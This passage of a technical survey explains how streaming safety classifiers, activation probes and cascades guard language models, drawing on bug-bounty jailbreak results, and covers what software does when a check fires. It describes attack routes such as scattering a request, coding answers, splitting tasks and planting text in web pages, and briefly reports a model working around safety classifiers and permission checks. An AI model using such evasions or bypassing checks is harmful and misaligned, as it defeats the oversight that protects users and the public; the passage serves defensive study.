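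Two language models are trained on this data, an input classifier that checks the request and an output classifier that checks the response. The output classifier doesn't see the request, and it can stop a response partway. The input classifier is also trained to block requests for coded answers, because the output classifier might be unable to decode an answer if only the request explains the code.

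### Predicting the whole response from its beginning

At each token, the output classifier computes a score $z_t$ and converts it into a probability, $p_t = \sigma(z_t) = 1/(1+e^{-z_t})$. This is its estimate, from the text so far, that the complete response will be harmful. If $y$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one, training minimises

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[-y\log p_t - (1-y)\log(1-p_t)\big]$$

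The first term is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps the classifier keep its general knowledge of language while it learns the labels. The sum penalises every $p_t$ that is far from the label of the whole response.

Copying the response's label to every token trains the classifier to predict, at each token, whether the full response will be harmful. If 30% of the training responses with a certain opening are harmful, the loss is smallest when the classifier gives that opening a probability of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.5, the opening gets through.

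In use, the software stops the response at the first token whose probability exceeds the threshold, and it can't reverse that decision. What matters is therefore the highest probability so far, the cumulative maximum:

$$m_t = \max_{\tau \le t} p_\tau$$

Suppose the classifier assigns a harmless response harm probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 at three tokens. The cumulative maximum is then 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. The third token adds $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.36$ to the loss if judged by its own probability, but $-\ln 0.3 \approx 1.20$ if judged by the cumulative maximum. One false spike raises the loss at every later token, just as it would block the rest of the answer for a user. In a harmful response, a later drop in probability adds nothing to the loss, because one flag is enough to stop the response.

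The drawback is that only the highest-scoring token receives a correction, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues therefore blend the two versions:

$$\tilde p_t = (1-\omega)\,p_t + \omega\, m_t$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 three-quarters of the way through training.

### Outside attackers

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. The prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers built from the same model. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 requests and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a method that got answers to ten CBRN questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the test, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

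The team graded the answers against a checklist of key information, which it generated from the answers that language models without safeguards gave to each question. An attack succeeded on a question if the response scored at least half as many points as the average unguarded answer.

None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required answers to be as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions, and no participant succeeded on more than six across all their reports. Even some of these successes probably overstate the harm, because the most successful participants often asked milder versions of the questions or got very long answers that scored points for their length.

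One report that at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak came from a fault in the surrounding software, which could send users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a response. That is nearly 100 words, enough for a good deal of technical detail. Operators therefore have to test what reaches the user as well as what the classifier flags.

The prototype was also far too strict for real use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refused 44% of requests at random would block at least one of ten questions 99.7% of the time, although an attacker could repeat the blocked ones. The bounty shows that classifiers can make universal jailbreaks hard to find, but not that they can do so at a refusal rate users would accept.

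Sharma and colleagues also estimated how much partial success would help someone following a process with many steps. They assumed a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on the best participant's six out of ten, and a partial answer otherwise. The chance of getting detailed answers at all of ten independent steps is then $0.6^{10}$, about 0.6%. They present this only as an illustration, and it probably overstates the protection, because a person who gets a poor answer at one step can try again.

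In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model. Its later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, reports one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

### What the output classifier added

Sharma and colleagues ran a random 10% of the participants' requests against several versions of the system.

| Version | Attacks that succeeded |
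|---|---|
| No safety training | About 16% |
| Safety training | About 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training, input and output classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier. The comparison doesn't include the output classifier alone, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks stopped by the input classifier could also have been stopped by the output classifier.

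Only 16% of attacks worked on a model with no safety training. Sharma and colleagues suggest this was because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. If so, many answers would have contained little of the checklist's information even without any defence.

### A version for ordinary traffic

For a more practical version, the team built classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and limited them to chemical weapons. They added many more rules describing harmless content. They then chose the pair of input and output thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while keeping false positives within set limits on public datasets. On longer conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats, the classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points.

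The main test used 5,681 attacks built with techniques left out of the training data. The classifiers reduced their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% is much higher than the 14% in the table because the team kept only attacks that worked on a model without safety training.

On 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The extra refusals amount to only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could easily be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase was larger for chemistry questions.

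The false-positive rate also depended heavily on the subject matter. When the team used the improved method with the broader rules from the bounty, the rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. A figure such as 0.38% therefore applies to one policy at one threshold, and operators shouldn't assume it holds for constitutional classifiers in general.

### Judging the request and response together

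In further tests, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the first-generation classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through a longer text that looked harmless, or have the model disguise its answer. Some disguised answers made sense only alongside the request, which the output classifier didn't see. Disguising the answers also made them less accurate, by widely varying amounts.

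Anthropic replaced the input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the request alone, then judges the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes it, always with the request in context. It saves intermediate results so it doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text for each batch.

The existing input classifier worked well in the new role without special training. The change raised the cost of the safeguards by about 50%, because the old output classifier was a smaller model.

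The attackers now had eight CBRN questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of them, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on a rebuilt version of the old system and two in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find. One of the two also worked on all eight and took 100 hours to find.

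Some of the improvement may come from reading the response. Cunningham and colleagues report that a request split into scattered pieces often became detectable only once the model began to answer, because the model put the pieces together. But an exchange classifier can also refuse before the model writes anything, so the totals don't show how many attacks it stopped by reading the output.

The classifier could also judge an answer by the question rather than by what the answer says, as an early version of HaloGuard did. That mistake may be tolerable in this field, since few users have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a nerve agent. It would matter more to a teacher who asks for a safe explanation of a dangerous subject.

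### A cheap check before an expensive one

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put two exchange classifiers in a cascade. A small one screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which decides whether to refuse. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two classifiers and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first passes on, the average cost is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

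The first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second would on the same traffic, and passed on about 10% of that traffic. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes $1/3 + 0.1 \approx 0.43$. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, so making the second stage more efficient would save little.

The first classifier in a cascade can raise many false alarms, because each one leads only to a closer check by the second. About 100,000 of every million exchanges went to the second classifier, and the whole system refused about 360.

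The second classifier never receives an exchange that the first one passed as safe, so it cannot correct the first one's misses. If the first classifier catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the cascade catches about 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing.

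The new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for only part of this reduction, since an updated second-stage classifier alone reduced compute by a factor of three.

In the bounty for this system, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts. None elicited answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unguarded model would give. But experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty results are therefore a poor guide to what the most capable attackers can do.

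### Training the probe

Most of the remaining cost came from running a separate language model on every exchange. Cunningham and colleagues therefore turned to a probe. If $\psi_t$ is the list of the guarded model's activations at token $t$, from every layer, the probe's score is a weighted sum:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Training sets the weights $W$ and the constant $b$. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations, the sum takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

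To keep a single false spike from ending a response, they averaged the scores over the last $M = 16$ tokens in training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 12, the average is −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The 12 alone would correspond to almost 100%. Averaging also causes a short delay. If the scores change from −4 to 4 and stay there, the average takes eight tokens to reach zero.

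In use, the probe instead keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so it stores one number per response rather than the last 16 that a window would need.

The loss has to deal with a second problem. Suppose two responses begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one later turns harmful. Labels for whole exchanges would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this effect by giving each token its own weight:

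$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\,\ell(y, \bar z_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_u/\tau}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the same penalty for a wrong probability as in the first generation's loss. The weights come from a softmax, as in token sampling, so the tokens the probe scores as most harmful get nearly all the weight. The temperature $\tau$ was 1.

For example, if the averaged scores at three points in a response are −3, −2 and 4, their weights are about 0.001, 0.002 and 0.997. The table compares the result with the one equal weights would give.

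| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with softmax weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.73 | 0.03 |
| Harmless | 1.40 | 4.01 |

If the response is harmful, the probe was right to flag the third point. Equal weights would still penalise it for treating the opening as harmless, but the softmax weights hardly do. If the response is harmless, that flag is a false alarm that would have stopped the text, and the softmax weights nearly triple the penalty compared with equal weights. The loss therefore penalises errors roughly according to their effect in a streaming system, where one confident flag is enough to stop the text.

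This goal differs from that of the first-generation classifier, which learned to predict how a response would end. The probe doesn't have to flag a response until the harmful part appears.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used in training. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the larger second-stage one. Using fewer layers, or leaving out either the averaging or the weights, made it worse. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests by itself.

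The test counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point. Some harmful text could therefore have reached the user before the flag, and the attacks' true success rate may be higher than the measured rate.

Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two separate classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the larger classifier's scores than the smaller classifier's did, so the probe was more likely to catch what the larger classifier missed. That makes sense, because both classifiers read the same text, while the probe reads the internal activations of the model that writes it.

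### The final system

In the production version, the probe scores every exchange while Claude writes. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the decision depends on both:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the combined score is $1.1 - 1.8 = -0.7$. The probe's score alone corresponds to an estimated 88% chance of harm, and the combined score to 33%. Keeping the probe's score is useful because it contains information that the classifier lacks.

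The probe passed on about 5.5% of the traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the cascade formula gives a compute figure of about 0.055, an eighth of the 0.43 for the earlier cascade. This agrees with the measurements in the next table, where the rebuilt first-generation system's compute is set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
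|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and convincing. Anthropic says the system would add only about 1% to the computation if applied to Claude Opus 4.0's traffic.

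The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If attempts were independent, attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The team also changed the questions and payment rules for the cascade, and the systems guarded different Claude models. The newer systems are probably more robust than the first, but the table isn't enough to rank them.

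Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38% in 2025. The older figure is a poor baseline because it came from a different system with narrower rules, measured on 5,000 conversations for a different model. Compared with the rebuilt first generation, the rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The production system refuses slightly more than either of the two systems before it.

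The 0.05% figure comes from a December 2025 trial on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The system flagged that share of all requests, including any harmful ones, so the share of harmless requests it flagged can't be much higher.

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic designed and graded the test. Cunningham and colleagues thank the British and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but the figures in the table come from Anthropic's own programme. Those figures apply only to CBRN questions, so they don't measure how well the system would detect fraud, threats or stolen passwords.

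### Use in current models

Anthropic has since used the same design against cyberattacks. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September, describes a probe that screens all traffic and sends anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. The probe's and classifier's verdicts together determine whether to block the conversation. The classifier's training data gives extra weight to long agentic tasks, which Anthropic considers the main route to widespread abuse.

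OpenAI's biology system, described earlier, also begins with a fast classifier that detects whether text is about biology. Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with their own first stage, which detects jailbreak attempts. Anthropic's cybersecurity probe, however, detects whether text is about cybersecurity, so the two companies' designs have become more alike.

Trajectory Labs, a contractor, also tested the new classifiers. Its testers worked for about 74 hours and made more than 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. They didn't get a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic reviewed the 11 possible breaks they reported and concluded that one was permitted defensive work and the other ten consisted of smaller requests, each of which its policy allows. When a task is split up this way, a classifier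 can apply its rules correctly to every exchange and still not prevent the overall task.

Anthropic's internal monitoring also found rare cases in which the model itself worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish the user's task. These and a few related cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. An output check designed for hostile users may therefore also have to handle a model that tries to bypass it.

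Wrongly blocked work is a much bigger problem in these models than the 0.05% figure from 2025 suggests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company keeps a safety margin by deliberately blocking some requests that are probably harmless, so an attack that only slightly misleads the classifier still yields nothing dangerous. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5, released in June, than for any earlier launch.

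After Amazon researchers reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Outside testers saw the effects of the original margin. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the safeguards rerouted about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, mostly science questions, to an older model. Another testing firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmarks contain far more advanced science than ordinary traffic does, so these rates are a poor guide to what the average user would see, though a biologist could reasonably expect frequent refusals.

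The effect of Fable 5.1's safeguards can be measured directly, because Anthropic offers the same model with looser safeguards to vetted organisations as Mythos 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post, points out that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to its cyber safeguards, which had acted on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to the Fable 5.1 system card, the model blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5.

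Rewriting the constitution can reduce false alarms, as Anthropic's work on biology requests shows. Anthropic initially blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5 so that it could release the model before a more precise classifier was ready. It then rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%.

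Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly get through. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still didn't get through after that update, because the same work can serve medicine or weapons, and a better classifier can't determine which one a stranger intends. Anthropic therefore checks the user instead. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the arrangement in place since November, in which organisations doing beneficial biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos, while everyone else gets the same model with the stronger safeguards.

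## What happens when a check fires

A flag has no effect until the software around the model acts on it. The action it takes affects what the user reads now and the conversation history the model receives on the next turn. *PGuard*, for example, only returns risk scores and leaves it to the application to report, interrupt or steer the response.

| Action | What the user sees | What should stay for the next turn |
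|---|---|---|
| Stop | The text so far, then a notice | Nothing from the stopped answer |
| Withhold | A notice, or a missing last part | Only the text that passed |
| Redact | An answer with a gap or placeholder | The redacted version |
| Replace with a refusal | A standard message | The message, or nothing |
| Regenerate | A different answer, after a wait | The answer that passed |
| Go back to an earlier point | A corrected answer | The corrected version |
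| Hand over to another model | An answer from the other model | That answer, sometimes after the first model's opening |
| Send to human review | Nothing unusual, or a wait | Whatever the reviewer allows |

### Stopping and withholding

When a streaming classifier stops a current Claude model, the stream ends with the label "refusal". According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, the label comes with a policy area, such as "cyber", and a short explanation that the developer can display. Like a truncated response, a refusal counts as a success, not an error. The label covers only classifier refusals. If the model itself declines, the refusal arrives as ordinary text.

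The user may already have read part of the answer when a check fires. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, developers should discard any partial output. They also have to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered the refusal, or clear the conversation, because otherwise the service will keep refusing. Clearing the conversation is simple, but the user can lose hours of context. In Anthropic's managed agents, a refused turn ends and the session goes idle, according to the same documentation.

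Customers pay for any output streamed before a refusal. If the refusal comes before any output, they pay only in certain categories, including biology, where Anthropic has measured few false positives. The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards.

Software can withhold text only if it delays showing it. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) points out that a monitor can recognise a violation and still fail by releasing the chunk that completes it. The monitor's decision also shouldn't depend on how the service divides the text into chunks. Even a short delay can help. In *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026), the model once repeated the system's instructions at the start of a translation, and users saw them before a final check rejected the response. Holding back the first 64 characters prevented this in the recorded case, but delayed the first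 visible text by about 1.5 seconds.

Redaction works for a phone number or a password, which the software can remove without spoiling the rest of the answer, but not for a dangerous procedure spread over the whole answer. The software should also store the redacted version in the conversation history. Otherwise the password will be in the model's input on the next turn, and the model may repeat it.

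### Handing over to another model

Claude's apps pass most blocked requests from the Fable models to a less capable Opus model. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the user sees a notice, and the new answer is labelled with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus unless the user switches back, and the original request can trigger the same check again if it is still in the conversation. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a block pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another model. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning are not passed to another model.

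The checks also read files, search results and stored memories, so a switch can happen because of text the user never typed.

Developers who use the API have to turn this fallback on. If the classifier acts partway through a streamed answer, the second model continues from the text already sent. Without streaming, Anthropic drops the partial text and the second model writes a new answer from the beginning. The same request can get a different answer solely because of whether it is streamed.

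If a second model continues the stream after a check fires, the system doesn't have to take back words the user has read. But the flagged opening can steer the second model, so that model's own safeguards matter more.

On the next turn, the developer sends back the text from both models and the marker between them, but drops the first model's reasoning and unfinished tool calls. For about an hour, the service sends later turns of that conversation directly to the second model. This avoids paying for refusals that would probably recur, but one false alarm can leave a developer with the weaker model for the rest of a task. UK AISI's testing software also supports fallback, so a test score for one model can include answers from another.

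### Agents and human review

Withdrawing an agent's text doesn't undo the actions the agent has already taken. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a rollback that restores an earlier checkpoint and runs a compensating action for each completed step that has one, such as a refund for a payment. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The design also lets the software refer an action to a human approver, who can allow a narrower version of it. If an action is irreversible, the approval has to come before it runs, and the user has to wait.

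Some agent software starts simple read-only tool calls before the model has finished its reply. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes two clean ways to handle an abandoned reply. The software can withdraw its text and tool results everywhere, or keep the text, mark it as partial and have the model continue. It should never store the reply as complete, though the harness in the paper did so when a stream closed with no reason given.

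Continuing a response is riskier after a moderation cut than after a lost connection. Earlier versions of the translation system salvaged sentences from responses that moderation had interrupted. A salvaged sentence could be matched to the wrong part of the source, and the translation then skipped a sentence without warning. The system no longer salvages these sentences because a moderation cut leaves no reliable point to continue from.

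### Regenerating until a response passes

An operator can instead discard a flagged response and have the model try again until one passes. This is rejection sampling. If the model writes response $y$ to context $c$ with probability $P(y \mid c)$, and the check blocks a share $f$ of its responses, the user receives $y$ with probability

$$P_{\text{pass}}(y \mid c) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{P(y \mid c)}{1-f} & \text{if } y \text{ passes} \\[6pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

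All passing responses keep their relative probabilities, so the result is the model's own distribution restricted to responses that pass. Each draw passes with probability $1-f$, and the expected number of draws is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k\,f^{\,k-1}(1-f) = \frac{1}{1-f}$$

Resampling until a response passes takes an average of 1.01 draws if the check blocks 1% of responses, two if it blocks half and 100 if it blocks 99%. An operator therefore needs a maximum number of tries and a fallback for when they all fail. Resampling also requires random sampling, because greedy decoding would produce the same blocked response every time.

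Regeneration has a more serious problem when the request itself is hostile. Suppose a jailbreak makes 90% of the model's responses harmful, and a guard catches 95% of those without ever flagging a harmless one. If the software stops at the first flag, 4.5% of requests yield a harmful answer. If it regenerates until something passes, the share is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1} \approx 31\%$$

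When an attack triggers the check, regenerating the output in effect repeats the attack for the attacker. Regeneration makes more sense for accidental faults, such as a stray insult or a broken format, where a second try will usually be fine.

Best-of-K sampling generates a fixed number of responses and keeps the one that scores highest. In *Generative AI Security* (2024), Zhu, Mu and colleagues described using a second model to score ten responses. They called this effective but noted that it costs about ten times as much to run. Generating the ten in parallel would shorten the wait, but the user still couldn't read anything until the scoring was done. Because best-of-K always returns a response, the highest-scoring one still needs to pass a threshold. If 99% of responses break a rule, all ten will do so about 90% of the time.

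### Why masking gives a different result

Masking also guarantees that banned text doesn't appear, but it changes the model's choices differently. Suppose a model starts half its answers with opening A and half with opening B. A leads to banned text 90% of the time, and B never does.

Masking has no effect until the banned text is about to appear. A therefore still begins 50% of answers, and each of them has to follow a continuation that the model would have chosen only one time in ten. Regeneration discards most of the answers that begin with A, which lowers A's share to

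$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 9\%$$

It blocks 45% of the drafts, so it needs 1.8 draws on average.

*AdapTrack* (2025) traces the difference to the rescaling after each mask. In the example, the remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.1 after A and 1 after B. Dividing by that total multiplies the probability of texts that begin with A by ten and leaves the probability of texts that begin with B unchanged.

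*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that, to match regeneration token by token, the software would have to multiply each token's probability by the chance that a response continuing from it passes. Calculating that chance exactly requires considering every possible continuation, which *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) calls intractable. The same paper reports that constrained models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, and that small models do so more often.

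One approximate method, from *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025), draws candidate tokens and checks only those, not the whole vocabulary. It also estimates how much probability the constraint has removed, and other software can use that estimate to correct the distortion. The method runs faster when the model's output already tends to satisfy the constraint.

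The distortion from masking may not matter much to an operator who only needs valid machine-readable output. It matters more with harmful content, because masking removes only the listed words and the model continues from text that was already leading to harm.

### Letting a safety score guide the text

Score-guided decoding tries to leave such a path earlier. A classifier estimates the value $V$ of each candidate token, meaning the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model writes that token next. One common method then reweights the candidates:

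$$P'(v) \propto P(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the guidance strength. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) instead mask every token whose value is below a threshold $c$.

In the example with two openings, A has a value of 0.1 and B a value of 1. The methods treat A as follows:

| Method | Factor applied to each opening | Answers that begin with A |
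|---|---|---|
| Masking the banned text | None | 50% |
| Exponential weighting, $\lambda = 2$ | $e^{2V}$ | 14% |
| Regeneration | $V$ | 9% |
| Threshold at 0.5 | 1 if $V \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 0% |

The threshold removes A entirely, including the one answer in ten that would have been safe. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of loss. If the model answers every prompt safely with probability $p$, the share of safe responses that the filter changes is at most

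$$\frac{c}{1-c} \cdot \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $p = 0.9$, this is 11% for a threshold of 0.5 and 2.8% for a threshold of 0.2. The proof assumes exact values, but in practice a probe estimates them. The team instead uses a sample of safe responses to set the threshold that gives a chosen rate of unnecessary changes.

The software draws one token and checks its value. If the token fails, the software draws 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the highest-scoring one if none does. The software therefore never stops a response, even when every option looks unsafe.

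On three datasets, the share of harmless responses rose from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%. The exponential method reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. The filter still performed well with random noise added to the scores.

These gains came at settings that allowed many unnecessary changes, though. The target rates were 45%, 85% and 65%, so the filter could alter up to that share of the responses that were already safe. Many of these changes may have been slight, but a filter with these settings is not a minimal intervention. The same Llama model labelled the probe's training data and judged the results, which may have favoured the method.

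### Teaching the model to take text back

A model can also learn to catch its own unsafe output. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024), Zhang, Chi and colleagues trained models to write a special reset token after an unsafe beginning and then start again. Users saw only the text after the reset, but the model could still read the earlier text while writing the new answer. With Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe responses to a set of harmful prompts fell from 5.3% to 1.5%.

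The model reset on about half of these prompts, but the ordinary version answered only about one in twenty unsafely, so most of the resets were probably unnecessary. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced 12% less useful text per second. The models almost never reset in tests unrelated to safety.

Starting again throws away a long answer even if only one sentence is bad. To avoid this, Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models in *BSAFE* to copy out the bad passage and write a replacement. On the team's own test, this cut the success rate of attacks that supplied the start of a harmful passage from 52–69% to 6–9%. But the training data hurt quality. In a later comparison, a model trained on it won only 28.2% of contests against an ordinary chat model.

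*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that doesn't need the copying. The model writes one token for the kind of violation and another that means "delete the last X tokens". Software removes those X tokens from the text the user sees, and the model continues from there.

The team created training examples by inserting harmful passages into good answers, so they knew both the right place to return to and the right continuation. They then used reinforcement learning, with another language model as critic. A safe response or a successful correction earned a reward of 1. The penalties were 0.5 for deleting harmless text, 0.2 for a failed correction, and 1 for leaving a violation in place.

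| Method | Harmful requests that succeeded | With harmful text planted mid-response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Improved examples, no reinforcement learning | 14–17% | 3–6% |
| Full method | 1–2% | 3–7% |

The deletions account for much of the effect. In one test, 1% of harmful requests succeeded against the full method, compared with 18% when the team blocked the deletion tokens. A critic with 82% accuracy instead of about 98% still brought the rate down to 2–4%. Scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, but such tests would seldom show whether a model deletes harmless passages from long answers.

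The new format uses about 73 fewer tokens per correction than copying out the bad passage, which saves roughly 2.5 to 3.5 seconds on hosted models. A streaming product still has to hold back enough text that the model can delete a bad passage before the user sees it. With a 50-token buffer and a model that writes 50 tokens per second, the user sees the text one second late. If the model then deletes 80 tokens, the user has already seen 30 of them.

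### A hard stop or a correction

When the fault is small, correcting the output is better than blocking it because the user keeps the rest, such as pages of working code that contained one offensive comment. Correction also makes false alarms less disruptive, since the user gets a slightly different answer instead of none.

Stopping the output is much easier to check than correcting it, because the text before the cut is exactly what the model would have written without the guard. Cao, Ding and colleagues used this property to test every threshold on one set of recorded outputs in *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026). A correction creates new text, so each setting needs a new run. To investigate a complaint, the operator also needs a record of what the software discarded.

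In the same video experiments, stopping generation prevented far more harmful frames than correcting it. When the guard flagged a chunk, one version of the system went back, regenerated it and pushed the generator's activations away from a "harmful" direction. The guard's score returned to the safe range in 88.3% of cases, but the average number of harmful frames shown fell only from 46.25 to 40.74 out of 81. Stopping when the guard flagged a chunk left about 6.

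Because the team had derived the harmful direction from the activations that the guard reads, the correction changed the guard's verdict but left most of the harmful content on screen. Checking each regenerated chunk with a separate model that looked at the actual frames reduced the number to 25, still four times as many as with stopping. Video differs from text, but a language model corrected by its own guard's score could fail in the same way, so a different guard should check the result.

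A faulty guard also does more damage when it guides decoding than when it can only stop a response. Stopping a response may cut off something useful but can't add text, while guiding decoding can change what an answer says without leaving a visible gap. In one of Einbinder and colleagues' examples, a user asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, and the filtered model offered tips on jewellery appraisal. In another, the unfiltered model declined to explain an incendiary weapon, but the filter led the model to start describing one.

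The jewellery answer is harmless, but the same mechanism could alter an account of a political event if the guard's policy treats the subject as sensitive. A reader would notice a refusal and might look elsewhere, but would have no sign that a smoothly rewritten answer had been changed.

A hard stop is the better default for weapons and similar dangers, where the whole answer is the problem. Correction is more useful for insults, leaked names and formatting errors, as long as the operator keeps the original text and tells the user when a correction changes the substance of the answer.

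## How much steering the combined constraints leave possible

An operator can apply a length limit, masks and scanners, a perplexity threshold and a guard classifier to every response. The table shows what each defence removes from each channel of steering, and what someone can still achieve when all four are in place.

| Channel | Length limit | Masks and scanners | Perplexity threshold | Guard classifier | What remains |
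|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Long answers | Listed strings, hidden characters | Much encoded or garbled text | Answers it recognises as harmful | Fluent text that the guard passes |
| Text planted in a web page or document | Long answers | Hidden characters, unapproved links | Much encoded or garbled text | Answers it recognises as harmful | A false summary or a biased recommendation |
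| Supplied opening words | Long continuations | Listed strings in the continuation | Openings the model would hardly have chosen, if scored | Harmful continuations | An ordinary opening that tilts the answer |
| Token biases and sampling settings | Long answers | Forced tokens that are on the list | Erratic text from a high temperature | Answers it recognises as harmful | A preference among permitted words |
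| Repeated attempts | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Nothing extra | Another chance of a miss |

Planted text is the hardest case for these defences. If text hidden in a web page leads an assistant to recommend the wrong supplier, the answer is short, fluent and harmless in itself, so none of the four checks will detect the problem. To catch the error, the operator would have to compare the answer with the documents it drew on.

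### Restrictions on what callers can set

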